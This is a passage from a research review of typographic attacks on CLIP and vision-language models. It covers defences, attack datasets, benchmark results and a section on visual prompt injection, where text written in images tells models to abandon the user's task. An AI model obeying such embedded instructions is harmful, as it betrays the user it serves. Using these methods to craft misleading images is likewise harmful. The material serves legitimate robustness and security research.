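Materzyńska and colleagues began by testing how closely CLIP's image encoder connects a written word with the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched ImageNet photographs with pictures of the class names. The encoder chose the right name 10.6% of the time, which is poor for a classifier but about a hundred times better than guessing among 1,000 names. CLIP could also read strings of random letters. It matched a picture of such a string with the same string as text 61.8% of the time, from among 20,000 strings, compared with 76.4% for real words. It had almost certainly never seen most of the random strings, so it must have some ability to process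 letters that doesn't depend on knowing the word. The team wondered whether they could separate this ability from recognizing objects.

Their defence leaves both encoders unchanged and adds one matrix, W, after them. W turns each embedding of 512 numbers into a list of 256, for images and labels alike, and the program compares these shorter lists. To train W, the team printed words on copies of ImageNet photographs, using nonsense strings for half of them. In simplified form, the quantity to make small is

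$$L = L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{writing}} + \gamma \, \| I - W W^{T} \|$$

The first term is a contrastive loss, like CLIP's own, for pairs that share an object: a photograph and its label, a photograph and its copy with a word on it, and that copy and the label. Minimizing it pulls the members of each pair together. The second term is the same kind of loss for pairs that share only writing, such as the copy and the word printed on it. It has a minus sign, so training pushes the members of these pairs apart. The last term, weighted by γ = 0.5, keeps W close to an orthogonal projection, which discards some directions of the embedding space and preserves distances and angles within the rest. Without this term, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell to 12.9%.

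The team tested the projection on 180 photographs of objects with words attached, and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. On ImageNet pictures with printed words, it rose only from 33.0% to 40.6%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the directions that W discards must carry some information about objects as well as spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues also used the embeddings to steer an image generator. With the original CLIP, the prompt "peas" produced pictures that contained the letters of the word. The projection removed the letters, and the pictures still showed peas.

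### Mixing old and new weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changed the image encoder itself. The obvious way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on examples of the new task. But a fine-tuned network often gets worse at things it could do before. The team's method, PAINT, fine-tunes the model and then mixes the weights from before and after:

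$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1 - \alpha) \, \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha \, \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.35, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.80 to 0.60 would become 0.73. The team chose α by testing different mixtures on held-out images from the new task and ImageNet, and taking the one with the best average accuracy. Mixing two networks often works when one started from the other, even though a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

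PAINT is a general method that Ilharco and colleagues also used to improve CLIP at counting objects and recognising digits. To defend against typographic attacks, they printed wrong scene names, in random fonts, sizes and colours, on photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They then fine-tuned the image encoder to give the right name anyway, keeping the text encoder frozen. On 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, the accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose by 41 percentage points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

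None of the objects or words in the 110 photographs were among the 397 scene names, and handwriting looks quite different from the computer fonts in the training pictures, so the model had apparently learned to give less weight to writing in general. Ilharco and colleagues also found that larger models were initially more vulnerable to the attack and that PAINT worked better on them.

### One extra word in the label

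The third defence, from Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, leaves the whole of CLIP unchanged. It adds an invented word before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a X dog". CLIP's text encoder converts every word of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. X is simply a new list of this kind, and its numbers are the only thing that Azuma and Matsui trained. They used 100 ImageNet classes and this objective:

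$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss is the ordinary classification loss, computed on pictures with a wrong class name printed on them and with X in the labels. The identity loss is meant to keep "X dog" meaning "dog". It uses the same pictures without the printed names, and it grows with the difference between the probabilities CLIP gives with and without X in the labels. With λ = 3, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell only from 61.6% to 60.9%. Without the identity loss, it fell to 55.4%.

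The prefix X changes only the label embeddings. The image encoder stays the same, so an attacked photograph has exactly the same embedding as before. A photograph of a dog with a tag reading "mouse" has an embedding close to that of "a photo of a mouse", and training moves the embedding of "a photo of a X mouse" away from the photograph's. Many of the errors remained even with this optimised prefix, so better wording alone does not solve the problem.

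Because the defence works through the labels, anyone with a large image archive can keep the embeddings they have already computed. For the same reason, it can only protect systems with class names to put X in front of, which rules out linear probes and most chat models. PAINT doesn't need class names, but it requires access to the model's weights. Neither method can therefore directly protect a closed chat model, as *QuISE* (2026) points out.

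Azuma and Matsui also tried their prefix on RegionCLIP, an open-vocabulary detector whose image encoder is a further-trained version of CLIP's. They printed a word inside the box around each object in the COCO photographs. When RegionCLIP was given the correct boxes, its score on a standard detection measure fell from 65.5 to 25.0 out of 100, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. When RegionCLIP had to find the boxes itself, the score fell from 29.6 to 11.0, and the prefix raised it only to 14.4. The attack therefore still worked after the further training, and the prefix recovered less than half of the lost score in both tests.

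### The three defences on one model

Azuma and Matsui ran all three defences on the same small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. The first two columns of figures are average accuracies over ten datasets, and the other three are accuracies on photographs of objects with words attached:

| Defence | Ordinary images | Wrong names printed | Materzyńska's photographs | Ilharco's photographs | Azuma and Matsui's photographs |
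|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 71.9% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

Which defence works best depends on the test. PAINT did best on printed names, which closely resemble its training pictures, and gained much less on photographs. The projection did best on the photographs its inventors had taken, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points. On pictures of food, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.0%. Azuma and Matsui's prefix had the best average of the three on photographs, as they report, but on their own set of 1,000 it got only four more right than the projection did.

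In Azuma and Matsui's test, PAINT gained only 8 points on the photographs for which Ilharco and colleagues had reported a gain of 41. Azuma and Matsui used a smaller model (ViT-B/32 instead of ViT-L/14), fine-tuned it on objects instead of scenes, and gave it a longer list of labels to choose from. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that the 41-point gain is not a general measure of how well PAINT works.

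With any of the three defences, CLIP still misclassified more than 40% of the 1,000 photographs. These defences are now mainly of historical interest, as baselines for later methods. *Dyslexify* (2025), for instance, presents switching off parts of CLIP as an alternative to all three.

### Sticky notes on household objects

The photographs have stayed in use longer than most of the defences. Materzyńska and colleagues described their set as 180 images of 20 objects with 8 attack words, but Azuma and Matsui counted 171 images of 19 objects. Either way, there are nine images per object, perhaps one for each attack word and one without any.

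For the second set, Ilharco and colleagues asked annotators to write the name of an object on a sticky note, put the note on a different object and take a picture with the object in the centre and the text visible. The annotators chose the objects and words themselves, and some chose the name of a similar object, such as "pineapple" for an artichoke, "ruler" for calipers and "CPU" for a graphics processor (GPU). In the original test, CLIP had only two options for each picture, the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

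Azuma and Matsui considered the two sets too small and made RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories. They put a tag on each object with the name of another object in the set, for example "pen" on a frisbee. They varied the lettering and the colours of the tag and ink at random, and photographed the objects with an iPhone from between 10 centimetres and 2 metres away, always with the whole word visible. The set appears to contain only tagged objects, so some of the errors on it may be mistakes that CLIP would have made without the tag.

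All three sets consist mainly of close-up pictures of small objects with a legible word on them. They provide little evidence about vehicles 50 metres away, words that are angled or partly hidden, or lettering blurred by movement. They also leave out writing that belongs in the scene, such as a brand name on a van, which a good defence should not suppress. Even RTA-100 covers only a tenth as many categories as ImageNet.

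The tests of all three defences also used a narrow choice of words, since the word on the note was always one of the candidate labels. The 2021 attacks with "meow" and dollar signs had already shown that an attack can work without using a label, and a defence that works against "Siamese cat" might not work against "meow". None of the tests included an attacker who knew which defence was in place and looked for words or lettering that would get past it. Such an attacker might succeed considerably more often than the people who wrote the sticky notes.

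In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues still tested their method on all three sets in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, and compared it with two earlier methods, including Defense-Prefix. They found the existing pictures too limited in both objects and text, and generated a more varied set with an image-editing model.

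## 2024: the attack reaches models that answer questions

The first three defences protected CLIP as a classifier. By the end of 2023, people could also show pictures to chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-source LLaVA and ask questions about them. It was hard to predict how a false label would affect these models. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder, so it might have inherited the full weakness. But LLaVA also has a language model that can describe a scene in sentences, including any misleading note in it, and this might have been enough to distinguish the note from the object.

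In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested printed words on GPT-4V, Google's Bard, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 and concluded that most such models were vulnerable. They then measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open-source model, using their Typographic Dataset.

### Four kinds of question

The smaller version of the dataset has 1,570 pictures and the larger one has 20,000. Besides asking what an object was, Cheng and colleagues asked about colours, the number of objects and matters of everyday knowledge. On each picture they printed a wrong answer picked at random, such as another colour or number, and the model had to choose between this and the right answer. These are the accuracies on the smaller version:

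| Task | LLaVA-1.5, no word | LLaVA-1.5, wrong word | InstructBLIP, no word | InstructBLIP, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 97.8% | 35.6% | 97.8% | 66.4% |
| Naming a colour | 89.5% | 59.5% | 86.8% | 59.5% |
| Counting | 74.4% | 40.0% | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| Everyday knowledge | 88.3% | 45.7% | 83.3% | 59.4% |

On objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it must have chosen the printed word about two times in three. It had nearly always identified the same pictures correctly before the word was added. Averaged over the four tasks, the printed word lowered its accuracy by 42.07 percentage points.

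The team varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the word before settling on one style of lettering. LLaVA-1.5 named 81.2% of the objects correctly with 3-pixel letters, but only 40.0% with 15-pixel letters. Letters smaller than 12 pixels had little effect on InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes larger images than the standard version of CLIP, which may let it read smaller print. At 20% opacity the word had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, but at 60% it lowered accuracy to 50.8%.

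Colour and position mattered less. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 58.8% across 23 colours and from 39.2% to 63.4% across 16 positions. Words in the corners generally reduced accuracy the least, but no colour or position made the word harmless.

The team also tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.6, which start from the same vision encoder but have different language models. The version with 13 billion parameters lost 32.8 points and the one with 34 billion lost 16.3. The larger language model apparently kept some false labels from changing the answer, and *SCAM* later found the same tendency on photographs of handwritten notes. The second version of MiniGPT-4 lost only 5.5 points, but this may be weak evidence about its reasoning, because other researchers found that it reads poorly.

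### Describing the picture first

Cheng and colleagues next changed the prompt but kept the same pictures. If LLaVA-1.5 then answered correctly, the information about the object must have been reaching it all along.

| What the prompt asked LLaVA-1.5 to do | Accuracy lost to the printed word |
|---|---|
| Answer with a letter | 42.07 points |
| Focus on the visual content, then answer with a letter | 31.6 points |
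| Describe the picture, then answer | 24.1 points |
| Describe its colours, shapes and composition in detail, then answer | 19.7 points |
| Describe it in detail, add what the first description missed, then answer | 18.2 points |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 13.90 points |

With the last prompt, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 78.1% on the attacked pictures and from 87.3% to 92.0% on ordinary pictures.

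The team ran a comparable test on CLIP with 500 pictures, adding labels of the form "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it". The added labels raised accuracy by 30 points for a base-sized CLIP and 58 points for a large one. The test measured the effect of a remedy that Shah and Branwen had discussed in 2021. Unlike those labels, the prompts for LLaVA work even if the user doesn't know the attack word.

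Cheng and colleagues suggest that the printed word draws the vision encoder's attention away from the object, and that a more informative prompt draws it back. They support this with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the parts of a picture that contribute most to a chosen output. For a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it, the map for the label "cat" highlighted the cat's face, and the map for "dog" highlighted the printed word.

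CLIP and LLaVA both encode the picture without access to the labels or the question, so the prompt can't literally change the encoder's output. The heat maps differ because they trace different model outputs back to the same picture.

The experiment shows that the encoder's output still contains information about the cat, and that the language model uses more of it when it has to write a description first. By the time LLaVA chooses an answer, the text it is continuing includes its own sentence about a cat, which competes with the printed word. The mistake therefore seems to arise both because the encoder represents the writing strongly and because the language model tends to follow the writing when it has to answer at once.

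*Words or Vision* (2025) offers some independent evidence for the second source. Its tests supplied the misleading text as ordinary text alongside the picture, so the text never passed through a vision encoder. When the text was relevant but contradicted the picture, the models still tended to favour the text, open models more so than proprietary ones.

Even the best prompt left a loss of nearly 14 points, mostly from questions about counting (18.7 points) and everyday knowledge (20.0). Colour questions lost only 5.6 points. A description may well mention the colour of a towel but is less likely to contain an exact count.

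### Misleading words chosen by a model

A word picked at random is often an implausible label for a photograph. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) prompted models for more plausible ones. They used five sets of photographs whose classes can be hard to tell apart: pet breeds, car models, flowers, aircraft models and dishes. They printed the text in white margins above and below each photograph so that it covered none of the image.

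The team compared random class names with two other kinds of text. The first was the name of a class similar to the correct one, which they found by asking a model or by searching with CLIP's encoder. For the second, they asked GPT-4V for a misleading class and a sentence to make it believable. For a photograph of an old Volkswagen, GPT-4V suggested "Audi" and a line that presented the car's old-fashioned look as a deliberate design choice.

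| Model | No text | Random class | Similar class, found with CLIP | Class and description from GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4, second version | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Average | 52.9% | 36.4% | 25.9% | 19.7% |

On average, the descriptions lowered accuracy by 33 points, about twice as much as random words did. The difference was largest for GPT-4V, which lost 7 points with a random class name and 41 with a class name and description. Its accuracy at identifying aircraft models fell from 44.6% without text to 37.4% with a random class name and 8.9% with a description.

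GPT-4V's language ability thus protected it mainly from obviously wrong labels. When a photograph could show either of two similar aircraft, a plausible caption can determine the model's answer. Trusting the caption would usually be sensible, and a person who couldn't tell the two aircraft apart would probably do the same.

The name "self-generated" fits only some of these attacks. GPT-4V wrote the descriptions used against all four models, and they worked on the other three too. Using CLIP's encoder to find similar classes was slightly more effective than asking LLaVA-1.5 (it reduced average accuracy to 25.9%, compared with 27.9%), so an attacker doesn't need a chat model to find a good word. The added sentence helped most when it fitted the picture. A sentence written for another picture added almost nothing against GPT-4V but further lowered the accuracy of the other three models.

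### Text that belongs in the scene

A person would spot most of these texts immediately, so several later studies tried to make them less conspicuous. If an attacker puts the same word on hundreds of pictures, a person or automatic filter that notices the word can block them all. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, therefore allowed each attack word only once in a set of pictures.

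The attacker then has to decide which word to put on which picture, because a word like "van" may work well on a bus and badly on a wolf. Wang and colleagues matched words to pictures by their similarity in CLIP's embedding space, which raised the attack's success on CLIP by 21% compared with random choice. CLIP similarities also worked for choosing words to attack InstructBLIP.

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested text on 100 pictures, using words that fitted the question, the picture, both or neither. For the question "What is on this left wrist?", "Tattoo" is a possible answer that doesn't match the picture, "Bench" names something in the picture that isn't an answer, "Bracelet" fits both and "Jessica" fits neither. Words that fitted both misled LLaVA-1.5 most often, and words that fitted neither misled it least often. In two pictures that the team examined point by point,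 the text had the most effect near the object the question asked about.

The system uses GPT-4o to choose a word and a surface where writing would look natural, such as a wall, a T-shirt or a sign. An image generator then draws the word there. In one example, the word "veggies" appears on the wall above an ice-cream freezer. GPT-4o's average error rate across six kinds of test rose from 15.83% to 33.79%. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but the first comes from pictures without an attack, so they must include ordinary mistakes. The attack added about 18 percentage points. For three open-source models, the average rose from 26.04% to 56.58%.

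The effect on GPT-4o depended heavily on the task. Its error rate rose from 0.2% to 7.8% for naming objects, but from 6.6% to 39.0% for everyday knowledge. Fitting the word naturally into the scene could also weaken the attack. LLaVA-1.5 misnamed 39.4% of objects when the word was fitted to the scene, compared with 43.8% when it was in the middle of the picture. The scene-fitted pictures scored between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10 for naturalness, well above the earlier attacks, though ChatGPT rather than people gave the scores. The team also printed four of the designs, put them up in real scenes and photographed them. These also misled models, but four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

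A third way to make an attack inconspicuous is to avoid naming the false class. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes an automatic search of about 87,000 logos and pieces of text from web images. Models were more likely to classify a person as a senior when the image contained the word "Retirement", a medical symbol or a misspelling such as "senors". Red-and-white designs pushed models towards "Japan". A symbol without lettering is not a typographic attack, but it exploits the same tendency of models to treat whatever often accompanies a thing as evidence of that thing.

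In this study, unlike many others, an attack counted only if the model still classified the picture correctly when a blank patch covered the same area. This rules out cases where the logo worked by hiding something important. Text worked best, followed by logos with text and then logos without it. CLIP was more vulnerable than SigLIP or LLaVA. Logos and words found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another, so an attacker could prepare them without access to the target model.

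### False labels and instructions

In all of these attacks, the user asks what an object is, and the writing in the picture serves as evidence for a wrong answer. Text in a picture can also be an instruction, such as to ignore the user's question and do something else. Researchers call this visual prompt injection. This report doesn't count it as a typographic attack, because the model may identify everything in the picture correctly and still follow the instruction.

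A false label exploits the association a model has learned between a written word and the object it names. An instruction written in the image instead takes advantage of chat models' training to carry out requests. In a model like LLaVA, the visual tokens enter the same sequence as the user's words, so if the model can read a sentence in the picture, it may treat it as another request. CLIP is vulnerable to false labels but not to instructions, because it cannot carry out requests.

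Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, tested the second attack on 500 pictures. They added a white margin above each picture and wrote an instruction there to drop the user's task and do a different one. They counted the attack as successful only if the model did the new task correctly and did not do the user's task.

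| Model | Share of cases in which the written instruction took over |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 15.8% |
| Gemini | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 1.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.6% |

This reverses the order of GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 under false labels, where a random class name reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by almost half and GPT-4V's by less than a tenth. The written instructions averaged 134 characters, and the weaker models often could not read them. Across the five models, the attack's success correlated with reading ability at 0.86, though five is a small sample. GPT-4V still complied more often when it received the same instruction as typed text rather than in an image.

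*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for pictures of a tiger with a written instruction not to describe the image. Larger models were generally better at following the instruction. A larger language model can therefore make a system less likely to accept a false label but more likely to obey a written command.

Some text is worded as a command but works as a false label. Cao and colleagues give the example of a street scene with pedestrians crossing, where the user asks what the car should do. The word "Proceed" in the picture changed the model's answer from "Slow Down" to "Proceed". It worked as a label because it was also a possible answer to the question. Later experiments with cars, drones and robots used signs of this kind to cause wrong actions.

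### Prompts as a defence

Kimura and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks that write instructions in an image from 15.8% to 1.8% on GPT-4V by adding a rule to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The rule told the model to ignore any instructions in the image and answer only the user's questions. It has little downside when users never need the model to follow instructions in a picture.

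False labels are hard for a model to rule out because most labels are true. Qraitem and colleagues told the four models they tested to ignore the text in the picture. GPT-4V improved the most and LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly, but InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 got worse, and none regained the accuracy it had without an attack. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* reports that prompts describing added logos and unrelated text reduced attack success by up to 15% and helped least against symbols without words.

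A model that always ignored text would fail at many useful tasks. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) object that the usual tests implicitly reward ignoring text, although a driving system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs in the same scene. Cheng and colleagues had encountered a small version of this problem when they printed both a sum and a wrong number on a picture, so that the model had to read the sum and ignore the number. LLaVA-1.5 solved 43.9% of the sums when the wrong number was 3 pixels high and 15.6% when it was 12 pixels high.

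In August 2026, *QuISE* compared several of these attacks on newer models. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 99.1% of questions correctly on photographs with handwritten notes and 86.8% on scene-fitted text, but only 54.8% on self-generated attacks. Good scores on handwritten notes therefore don't show that a model can withstand well-chosen words. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on the self-generated attacks. Some of these errors are ordinary confusions between similar breeds or aircraft, which GPT-4V also made without any text. Prompting GPT-4.1-mini to look for suspicious text before answering raised its score on scene-fitted text to 93.4%, but lowered it to 50.8% on self-generated attacks.

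The same study altered the attack word in 600 pictures to test what makes it effective. Two open models averaged 57.1% accuracy under attack. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the word raised accuracy only to 64.6%, whereas changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. Size and contrast matter until the model can read the word, as the Typographic Dataset had shown. After that, most of the effect comes from the word's meaning.

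The defence in *QuISE* uses this result. It asks the model which writing in the picture could affect the answer, makes two copies of the picture with different irrelevant words in those places, and accepts a new answer only if the model gives it for both copies. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. If the question depends on the writing, the model will usually give different answers for the two copies, so the original answer stands and the model can still read a shop sign. The defence raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on self-generated attacks from 54.8% to 76.7%. However, Qwen2.5-VL, one of the open models, kept only about 80% of its usual score on questions that require reading.

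## 2025: measuring 111 models on photographed attacks

Most attacks on chat models in 2024 used words that a program had printed onto existing pictures. Photographs of real attacks were scarce, and the three available sets each covered 100 objects or fewer. In April 2025, researchers in Berlin released a more varied set called *SCAM*, short for Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models. They tested 111 models on it, enough to compare models that differ mainly in one respect, such as their training data.

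### Three versions of every scene

Nine people took the photographs with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 object labels and 206 attack words. The 660 labels slightly overstate the variety, since "trash bin", "trash can" and "trashcan" count separately, but 437 occur only once. Some attack words, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter on a road.

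The team also made two edited versions of each photograph. For the clean version, they covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving a blank note. For the synthetic version, they put the word back in a computer font and the original ink colour. The note hides the same part of the scene in all three versions, so if a model fails only when the note has a word on it, the word must be the cause. RTA-100, the largest earlier set, has no such control.

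The contrastive models chose between two labels, the object and the attack word. For each label, the program averaged the embeddings of 32 phrasings, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock". The generative models got the same two options as a multiple-choice question and had to reply with only a letter. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

### Equal scores until the note has a word on it

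The 99 contrastive models lost 26 percentage points on average when the note had a handwritten word on it, and 36 points when the word was synthetic. These are the accuracies of two contrastive models and nine of the twelve generative ones:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Synthetic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
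| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.24% | 58.05% | 64.80% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.42% | 81.67% | 83.65% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.88% | 71.01% | 74.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
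| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

When the note was blank, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 and the SigLIP model had the same score, so a buyer couldn't tell from an ordinary accuracy test which one is easier to fool. When the note had a handwritten word on it, the OpenAI model chose that word about two times in three. It did almost as badly on the older photographs, scoring 33.64% on Ilharco and colleagues' set and 39.90% on RTA-100, so the low score isn't limited to the Berlin pictures.

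All the LLaVA models in the test use this version of CLIP as their vision encoder, and the two smaller ones in the table lost about 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8 points and GPT-4o about 3. Out of 1,162 photographs, GPT-4o's mistakes rose from about 6 to 37, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 8 to 103.

### Training data and patch size

The OpenCLIP project, which trains open versions of CLIP, has trained the ViT-B-16 network on many datasets. With handwritten notes, ten of these versions scored between 68.39% and 91.82%. Several were trained on CommonPool, a pool of web images that researchers had filtered in different ways. The version trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.72%. The score was 91.82% when the filter kept only images whose captions mentioned an ImageNet class, and 71.15% when it kept the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP ranked as the best matches. This fits the earlier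 finding that the second kind of filter favours captions that repeat the writing in the picture.

The amount of training differs too. OpenCLIP's model names include the number of examples each model saw, and the versions that did best saw 1 billion. On DataComp, a cleaned selection from the same pool, the version that saw 1 billion examples scored 80.10%, while one that saw 13 billion examples from a larger selection scored 68.39%. Thirteen small models saw between 13 and 128 million examples, and on average handwritten words did not lower their accuracy. One scored 88.11% with blank notes and 89.84% with handwritten words.

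These 13 models had probably not learned to read. They were also the worst at recognising the objects, with clean scores between 73% and 91%. Leaving them out raises the average loss of the contrastive models from 26 to about 30 points. A small loss can therefore mean either that a model recognises objects well despite the writing or that it can't read the writing.

Patch size also affected how easily a model was fooled. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels or 196 patches of 16 × 16, so an encoder with smaller patches receives the letters in finer detail. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 are nearly the same network apart from patch size, and the *SCAM* results include both for six training sets. On five of them, ViT-B-16 was easier to fool, by 5.5 to 21 points. On the sixth, LAION-400M, it did about 5 points better.

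But finer detail doesn't always help the attacker. The SigLIP model in the table has a version for images of 512 × 512 pixels, with about five times as many patches. That version scored 85.70% with handwritten words, compared with 81.40% for the version that takes smaller images.

A contrastive model's parameter count had no clear effect on its score. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B-16 scored 69.16%, the larger ViT-L-14 scored 62.53%, and ViT-bigG-14, several times larger still, scored 70.89%. Ilharco and colleagues had found in 2022 that larger versions of OpenAI's CLIP were more vulnerable, but patch size may explain much of that. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 scored 60.81% on the Berlin photographs, while its ViT-B-16 and much larger ViT-L-14 scored almost the same, at 39.71% and 40.14%.

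Average accuracy fell as the note took up a larger share of the picture. Cheng and colleagues had found the same for printed words of different sizes. However, the photographers did not vary note size independently, so pictures with large notes may also differ in other ways, such as the distance of the camera.

### A more robust encoder that didn't help LLaVA

The LLaVA models have the same vision encoder, so the differences between them must arise after it. With handwritten notes, the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters both scored about 58%, while the version with 34 billion scored 84.85%, 51 points more than the encoder scores as a classifier on its own. Gemma 3 shows a similar jump at its largest size. The largest LLaVA model also has a different language model, Yi, so its size may not be the only reason for its higher score.

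A larger language model does not guarantee a better result across model families either. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 14 points lower than the largest LLaVA.

If part of the weakness comes from the encoder, replacing it should help. The team tested this by training a new version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder called CLIPA, keeping the language model and training procedure the same. When tested on its own, CLIPA loses 25 points to handwritten notes, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder.

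| LLaVA-1.5 with | Blank note | Handwritten word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's encoder | 97.16% | 54.69% | 42.5 |
| CLIPA | 89.66% | 45.48% | 44.2 |

The new LLaVA performed worse than the original with and without the attack, and the attack lowered its performance slightly more. It also did worse on six general tests of image understanding and reading. The team used only one small language model and did not tune the training for the new encoder, so a more careful attempt might still work.

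Gemma 3's results also suggest that the paper's conclusion that chat models inherit the weakness from their encoders is too simple. SigLIP models of the same size as its encoder scored between 84% and 89% on their own with handwritten notes, but Gemma 3 scored only 58% with 4 billion parameters and 52% with 12 billion. A chat model can therefore be much more vulnerable than models like its encoder, or much less vulnerable, like the largest LLaVA.

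One possible reason is that the test on contrastive models measures the encoder's overall embedding, while the test on LLaVA measures the encoder's patch features. An encoder could keep a word from dominating the overall embedding and still pass on patch features that let the language model read it.

The larger LLaVA models were also better at reading. On OCRBench, a reading test, the score rose from 532 for a version with 7 billion parameters to 574 for the one with 34 billion. Resisting a false label evidently doesn't require a model to read less well. (Kimura and colleagues found that better readers were easier to hijack, but with written instructions instead of false labels.)

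Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question hardly changed the results. Cheng and colleagues had more success with prompts that made LLaVA describe the picture before answering. Even with the warning, the models in the Berlin test had to reply with a single letter, so they could not describe the picture first.

### Whether printed words can replace handwritten ones

Taking photographs is slow, and most researchers still print words onto existing images. The *SCAM* team concluded that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones. To check this, they counted how often the handwritten and synthetic versions of the same scene fooled a model. These are the average counts per model, leaving out the contrastive models that scored 90% or less with blank notes:

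| Outcome for the same scene | Contrastive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks worked | 341 | 201 |
| Only the handwritten word worked | 18 | 124 |
| Only the synthetic word worked | 154 | 96 |
| Neither worked | 648 | 741 |

The handwritten word fooled contrastive models in 359 scenes on average. The synthetic word also fooled them in 341 of those scenes, or 95%, and in 154 others. Its success rate was 43%, compared with 31% for handwriting, perhaps because a clean font is easier to read. Synthetic tests therefore identify almost every scene in which a real note would fool a contrastive model, but they overestimate how often that would happen.

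The pattern is different for generative models. The overall success rates are close, at 28% for handwriting and 26% for synthetic words. But of the 325 scenes where the handwritten word worked, the synthetic one also worked in only 201, or 62%. Synthetic words therefore give a fair estimate of how often handwriting fools these models, but are a poor guide to which notes will do so. Results also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 137 around the figure of 201.

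For both kinds of model, about two-thirds of the synthetic attacks that worked also worked in handwriting, so an attacker could usefully test words on a computer before writing one on a real note.

The comparison covers only one kind of synthetic attack, in which a printed word replaces the handwriting in a real scene. Many other studies spread the word across the picture or put it in a white margin. The Berlin results show that print and handwriting have similar average effects on generative models, but not that any printed word can substitute for an object in the scene.

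### What a choice between two answers hides

For the clock photograph, the test allows only two answers, "clock" and "taxi". A user who asks what the object is would not normally suggest "taxi", and a chat model might reply that it is a clock with a note on it. Limiting the answers this way may make the attack look more effective than it would be in use.

In other respects, the test is easy. The attack words are unrelated to the objects, so a model needs only a rough idea of what it is looking at to reject them. It doesn't have to tell a clock from a kitchen timer when a note on the clock reads "timer". The test also cannot detect cases where the writing pushes a model towards an answer that is neither the object nor the written word.

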